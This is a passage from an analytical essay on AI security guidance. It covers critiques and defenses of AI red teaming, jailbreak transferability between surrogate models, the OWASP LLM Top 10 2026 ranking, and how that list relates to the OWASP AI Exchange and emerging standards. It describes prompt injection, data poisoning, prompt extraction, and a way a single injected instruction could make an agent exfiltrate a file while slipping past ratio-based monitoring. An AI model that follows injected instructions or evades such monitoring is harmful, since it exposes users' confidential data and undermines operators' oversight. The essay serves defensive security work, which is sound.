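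*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) gives the general idea some support. It compared 20 language models and found that attacks transferred well between the most similar ones, though also between some dissimilar ones. It measured similarity by whether two models place the same prompts close together, not by CKA, so the thresholds of 0.55 and 0.35 may not apply to language models. Cox now says that CKA is only one possible measure, which is sensible but leaves users of language models without thresholds.

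Another obstacle is that CKA requires the responses of a model's neurons, which a company that rents a language model over the internet usually can't see. The company could run attacks from several surrogates and count how many work, but it couldn't use CKA to check how similar the surrogates are to the target.

### Cox's case against AI red teaming

Cox's criticism of red teaming follows from the argument about coverage. In the 2026 interview with GlobalDots, she described teams that "spray a bunch of prompts" at a model, block the ones that work, and call the result an improvement. She said this provides no meaningful security because the number of possible attacks is effectively infinite. Blocking a prompt stops only that prompt, and an attacker can often reword it.

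She contrasted this with ordinary penetration testing, which she said can find nearly all the attacks known to be relevant. That somewhat overstates its reliability, since penetration testers also miss things. The bigger difference is that correcting a faulty line of code usually removes every attack that depended on it, while adding a filter for one prompt leaves the model's weakness in place.

Cox also dislikes the name "AI red teaming." In conventional security, a red team may try to get into a building or deceive employees, so she prefers "AI security test" for work that consists of typing prompts. Her objection to the term is reasonable. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also notes that terms borrowed from cybersecurity don't fit AI systems perfectly and that it is unclear what it means to "break" a model.

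Her alternative starts with a threat model, which the team uses to decide what to test for, so the tests can be few and specific. After release, the team monitors the system against thresholds it set in advance. She gave GlobalDots a made-up example of a system that processes red and blue dots. It alerts a person if the ratio of red to blue rises by 27%, for instance from a normal 100 red dots per 100 blue to 127.

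This kind of monitoring is suited to detecting attacks that need many attempts or gradually change a model's behavior. It is less likely to catch a single prompt injection that makes an agent send one confidential file, because one file hardly changes any ratio. For agents, a team would also need rules about individual actions, such as holding any message to an unknown address until someone approves it.

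### What defenders of red teaming say

The best reply is that Cox is criticizing a narrow version of AI red teaming. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026), a tester at the security firm SpecterOps says that most organizations build applications around someone else's model. He therefore tests the whole system, including its logins, data stores and connections to other software, which he considers the real attack surface.

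This largely avoids the problem of infinite attacks. There may be endless ways to word a malicious request, but a chatbot has a limited number of accounts and tools. If a red team finds that the chatbot can read every customer's records, the company can remove that permission, and then no wording will get the records out through that account. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends a test based on the same idea, in which testers send forbidden requests to an agent's tools, bypassing the model.

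Others doubt that advanced mathematics is the right place to start. Willison (2025), a software developer, summarized Microsoft's lessons from red teaming 100 generative AI products. One was that plain prompts mattered more against language models than the mathematical attacks the team had used on older systems. The abstract of the ICML talk *How (not) to hack AI?* similarly describes attacks on language models as much easier for people to write by hand, and criticizes research for neglecting attacks spread over a long conversation. This is a good reason to try simple attacks before training surrogates. It doesn't justify blocking prompts one at a time, though, since attackers can write new ones just as easily.

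Red teaming can also measure how well a model resists attacks. According to Latent Space, Anthropic used a tool from the security company Gray Swan to evaluate its models' resistance to prompt injection in coding environments. A developer that runs the same attacks on each new version can learn whether resistance is improving without claiming to have found every attack.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, argues that many comparisons of attack success rates compare things that aren't comparable. For example, an attack that works 10% of the time will work at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. Two companies with equally vulnerable models could therefore report 10% and 65% if one counts single attempts and the other counts any success in ten. This supports Cox's complaint in *250 Seconds To Breach* about teams that boast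 of how many attacks they ran without explaining what the number means.

People who do this work share some of her frustration. Schulhoff, who runs a large red-teaming competition, attacks the industry in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticize the field for focusing on flaws in individual models and neglecting the wider systems around them. They still consider red teaming a small part of the solution. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Red Teaming* page gives buyers criteria for judging vendors, which is more practical for most companies than rejecting the whole market.

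Truong also responds to the surrogate method in *Beyond Mapping Adversarial Subspaces*, calling the paper that proposed it an important milestone but arguing that if the subspaces are too large to map, the answer is to design systems differently. Cox would probably agree in part, since she told GlobalDots that companies should consider whether they need AI at all. Both sides of the wider dispute have a financial interest in it, since the firms she criticizes sell red teaming, while she offers training in threat modeling and paid help with her method.

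Cox has also contributed to red-teaming guidance through her role on the Exchange's core red team and, according to her interview with GlobalDots, through work on red-teaming requirements related to the EU AI Act. The testing page already recommends much of what she wants, including a threat model before the tests, attacks tailored to the system and a record of what wasn't tested. It doesn't mention CKA or recommend including dissimilar surrogates, and it still uses the term "AI red teaming" for the work.

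## The LLM Top 10 and how practitioners have received the guide

OWASP also publishes a much shorter document on AI security, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, or LLM Top 10. It ranks the ten risks its contributors consider most serious in chatbots, AI agents and other software built on large language models. It is a separate project from the Exchange and has different leaders.

### From the first list to the 2026 edition

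OWASP launched the project in May 2023, when businesses were adopting language models quickly and had little guidance on securing them. The first list came out that year, and the second, called the 2025 edition, followed in November 2024. Contributors developed it through brainstorming, votes and feedback from practitioners, according to OWASP (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reports that the disclosure of sensitive information rose from sixth place to second.

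The third and current edition came out in early August 2026, but the exact day is unclear. OWASP (2026) dates the download page August 3, while Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, gives August 4. Eric (2026), a blogger on the Taiwanese site iThome, reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that the cover was first dated August 4, but by August 12 the document's publication date was marked as pending. That day, OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition as the latest.

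These are the ten entries, with their earlier ranks from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026):

| 2026 | Risk | What it means | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 |
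| 4 | Supply chain | A model or component from outside is unsafe | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or disrupts the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or software act on false output | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract instructions and other text meant only for the model | 7 |
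| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws affect the index an application uses to find documents | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays harmful output | 5 |

Invicti, a security software company, calls excessive agency the biggest climber, but unbounded consumption rose by four places and excessive agency by three.

The 2026 edition is the first to use records of real incidents. OWASP collected 7,714 from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, so a risk that scores high in the vote can rank above one that scores much higher on incidents.

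This helps explain the positions of prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it wouldn't have made the list based on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injection incidents to security teams' strong efforts to stop them, which leave fewer successful attacks to reach public databases. That may be right, but the number would also be low if attacks seldom succeeded even without those efforts, or if victims didn't report them. The incident data is more persuasive for sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, where it largely agrees with the vote.

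### A separate flagship

The OWASP GenAI Security Project grew out of the LLM Top 10. From early 2024, the volunteers added other material, including a governance checklist and a guide to deepfakes. In March 2025, OWASP gave the whole project its current name and made the list one initiative within it (OWASP, 2025).

This project and the Exchange both became flagships that month. Springett, as vice chair of OWASP's board, had proposed them together in February in *Flagship status for two AI projects* (2025). At the time, the list was at OWASP's "Lab" level and the Exchange was one level below, at "Incubator". Björn Kimminich, reporting on a meeting of the project committee, replied that flagship status doesn't depend on those levels. He said the board alone makes the decision because strategic or political factors may matter.

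In its announcement for the GenAI Security Project, OWASP described flagship status as a high bar that requires a thorough evaluation. Both accounts can be true, but flagship status is better evidence that OWASP considers the Exchange important than that anyone has checked its advice in detail.

### How the two differ

The list is meant to help people learn about the main risks quickly and set priorities. The Exchange is for working out which threats apply to a particular system and what to do about them. In OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the Exchange's editors recommend the list for "quick awareness" and their own guide for securing a system. For an audit, they recommend a third OWASP project, a structured checklist called the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS).

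The Exchange has the wider scope in most respects, because it also covers systems that don't use language models. The imaginary payments company with its own fraud detector would find little about its main problems in the LLM Top 10. But the list is wider in one respect, because it includes misinformation even when nobody has attacked the system. The Exchange treats a model's ordinary errors as outside security, except where the same controls limit the damage.

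Each edition of the LLM Top 10 is a single document that gives attack scenarios and countermeasures for each risk. It covers models used as components of an application. A second list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers models that act through tools and keep memories between sessions, so a team building an agent needs both. The Exchange instead covers agents in the same pages as other AI systems, on the grounds that the underlying threats are the same.

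The LLM Top 10 has had three editions in about three years, while the Exchange's editors update their text continuously. Continuous editing keeps up with new attacks better, but a dated edition is easier to cite in a contract or audit. A citation needs the year because entry numbers change between editions. LLM07 was system prompt leakage in 2025 and is misinformation in 2026.

The two projects agree on the most important advice about prompt injection, which is to expect some attacks to succeed and limit what the model can do when they do. In the 2026 list, this advice reads "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled".

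### Matching the list to the guide

The Exchange has a table that relates generative AI's particular problems to the 2026 list. Five of the list's entries correspond to the guide's threats and controls roughly as follows:

| LLM Top 10 (2026) | Threat in the Exchange | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Filter inputs and outputs, separate untrusted text from instructions, limit the model's permissions |
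| 3. Excessive agency | No separate threat; it makes other threats more harmful | Limit the model's permissions, add human or rule-based oversight |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning and direct tampering with the model | Check data quality, protect the development environment, make the model resistant to poison |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | AI resource exhaustion | Limit requests and resources, reject inputs designed to overload the system |
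| 10. Improper output handling | Output contains conventional injection | Encode output so that other software treats it as plain text |

The row for excessive agency shows how differently the two projects classify problems. In the LLM Top 10, an email assistant that can delete messages when it only needs to read them has excessive agency, whether or not anyone attacks it. In the Exchange, the threat might be a prompt injection meant to make the assistant delete everything, and the unnecessary permission makes the attack much more damaging. In both cases, the remedy is to remove the permission.

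Two of the guide's threats have no entry of their own on the list: evasion attacks on predictive models, such as spam filters, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training data. OWASP's example of membership inference is a model trained on criminals' histories, where a person's presence in the data reveals a conviction or an accusation. The list's entry on sensitive information disclosure overlaps with membership inference, and OWASP considers the risk low or nonexistent for generative models, so the lack of a separate entry is reasonable.

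The Exchange's editors also warn that the LLM Top 10 "does not include the security of prompts". They seem to mean input data leaks, which their table marks as not covered. For example, a consultancy might send passages from confidential client reports to a cloud-hosted model along with each question, and someone could steal the passages in transit or from the provider's logs.

The warning is too broad for the 2026 edition. Hidden context exposure covers system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), descriptions of the model's tools, and retrieved text. According to Coker, sensitive information disclosure typically involves confidential data that users typed in and the system later revealed. Coker also defines it as exposure through an unauthorized channel, which could include a stolen log. A more accurate warning would be that the list has no separate entry for prompts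 stolen in transit or from storage.

The table uses the 2026 numbering but omits both hidden context exposure and vector and embedding weaknesses, although the guide covers them. For instance, the guide explains that someone who can read an application's stored embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text for searching, may be able to reconstruct the text without querying the model.

On its contributors' page, OWASP credits Anthony Glynn and Deepanshu Goyal with linking the Exchange to the LLM Top 10, but doesn't mention the list in Cox's credit. The connection is rather one-sided. An appendix to the 2026 list maps its risks to nine other frameworks, three of them with OWASP in their names, but Invicti's account of those nine doesn't include the Exchange.

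### Contributions to standards

The best evidence that people use the Exchange is its role in two formal standards. OWASP says the Exchange contributed 70 pages to each through an official partnership with the standards bodies, though the project may be overstating how much of its text the standards contain. OWASP also says EU member states elected van der Veer a co-editor of the work on the AI Act.

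One of the standards, prEN 18282, sets out cybersecurity specifications for AI systems and is intended to support the EU AI Act. It is still a draft, which the European standards bodies sent to their members for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18282*, 2026). In Germany, the public could comment until July 15, according to DIN (2026), the national standards body.

A formal vote normally follows the comment stage. But under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip that vote if the response is positive. Comments are then left for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, any text the Exchange supplied for the draft is more likely to remain in the first published standard.

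The other standard, ISO/IEC 27090, gives organizations guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was published on October 14, 2026, according to *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. ISO's summary, reproduced in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, mentions data poisoning and model theft and stresses that established security practices remain essential. The Exchange takes the same approach, though any competent guide to the subject might do so too.

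The draft of prEN 18282 has only 57 pages, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and an April 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090 had 46, according to DIN Media's *Cybersecurity* (2025). So 70 pages from the Exchange can't have gone into either draft unchanged, unless they were much shorter than the drafts' pages. OWASP may be counting everything its members submitted, including material that the committees cut, condensed or merged with other people's proposals.

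The guide is free, but DIN's copy of the European draft costs €149.80, so few readers are likely to compare the two to see how much of the submitted text remains in the draft. Cox lists the EU requirements team among her roles, but the page totals don't show how much of the submitted text was hers.

### Other use, reviews and endorsements

SANS formally collaborates with the Exchange. OWASP says the guide's summary of AI security essentials aligns completely with SANS's own guidelines, so readers won't get conflicting advice from the two. The agreement is weaker evidence of outside approval, because SANS helped develop the summary.

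EXIN, an examination institute, also offers a certification, and academics have used the guide in work such as ThreatFinderAI, a tool for threat modeling AI systems. Both suggest that teachers and researchers find the guide's categories convenient, but neither shows whether the recommended controls work.

Few practitioners outside the project seem to have reviewed the guide in detail. The LLM Top 10 gets far more public attention. OWASP (2026) reported over 10,000 downloads of the new edition in its first 48 hours and more than 30,000 LinkedIn members for the GenAI Security Project. Trade publications covered the release, including Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media (*OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). A continuously edited guide rarely gives journalists something to report the way a changed ranking does.

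Attention doesn't prove the list's quality either, and some of the praise comes from companies with something to sell. OWASP's announcement quotes several security firms, including new sponsors. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, points out that Steve Wilson, who co-led the list, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Constantin advises reading Wilson's column on the subject with both roles in mind.

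The Exchange's site has three endorsements under a heading about "industry giants". Prateek Kalasannavar, a security engineer at Lenovo, comes closest to describing use of the guide, saying it helps his company map possible attacks and document methods for testing AI. Dimitri van Zantvliet of Dutch Railways likes that it spares engineers irrelevant checklists, which its risk analysis is meant to do. Sri Manda of Peloton mainly praises the project for bringing security experts into the writing of standards, and doesn't describe using the guide.

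These statements are the weakest evidence because the project chose them and none includes a measured result. None mentions Cox or federated learning. Kalasannavar's remark about testing is the closest to her subjects, but she shares credit for that section with several other people. No outside reviewer seems to have assessed her parts of the guide specifically.

### Length, overlap and missing evidence

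The Exchange is 383 pages long by OWASP's latest count, which is a lot to read for someone securing one chatbot. Some of it is repetitive, and the overview prints the same long list of controls twice. OWASP says most readers shouldn't read everything. They can find the parts that apply to them with the search function, the index or the questions in the risk analysis. An AI tool, Threat Advisor, also interviews users about a system and suggests threats.

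These aids help, though Threat Advisor requires a Google account. OWASP says users' data stays in their own Google workspace, but some companies may still not want to describe an unprotected system there. Someone who knows the system also needs to check any suggested list of threats, since missing a threat could be worse than including an unnecessary one.

Overlap between OWASP's projects is a harder problem. The Exchange and the GenAI Security Project both publish advice on agents and red teaming, and AISVS covers many of the same systems from an auditor's point of view. The Exchange's editors complain that AI security guidance is fragmented and inconsistent. Their recommendations on which project to use for which purpose are sensible, but readers have to visit the Exchange's site to see them.

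The editors seem aware that too few people find the guide. Their plans for 2026 included making the site easier for search engines and AI models to find, mostly by "getting links". They also planned to map the guide to other leading frameworks. OpenCRE, a catalog that links requirements across security standards, already connects the Exchange with many of them.

Scott Clinton, co-chair of the GenAI Security Project, has defended publishing quickly and revising often. In IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond ‘Top 10’*, he said that company boards won't wait for security guidance before adopting AI. This is a good reason to publish early advice on agents, but it doesn't explain why two projects in the same foundation need to do it.

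The most serious gap is that there seems to be no study of whether organizations that use the Exchange have fewer or less costly incidents. Such a study would be difficult because many incidents never become public. Companies that voluntarily adopt a long security guide are also probably more careful to begin with, so a simple comparison would overstate the guide's benefit. The incident records behind the 2026 LLM Top 10 don't help, because they show what went wrong but not which guidance the victims had followed.

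OWASP doesn't answer this for the guide as a whole, but it recommends trying individual controls in a simulated environment and adjusting them based on results from the live system. For example, a team could run the same 200 prompt injections before and after adding a filter, and count how many succeed and how many legitimate requests the filter blocks.
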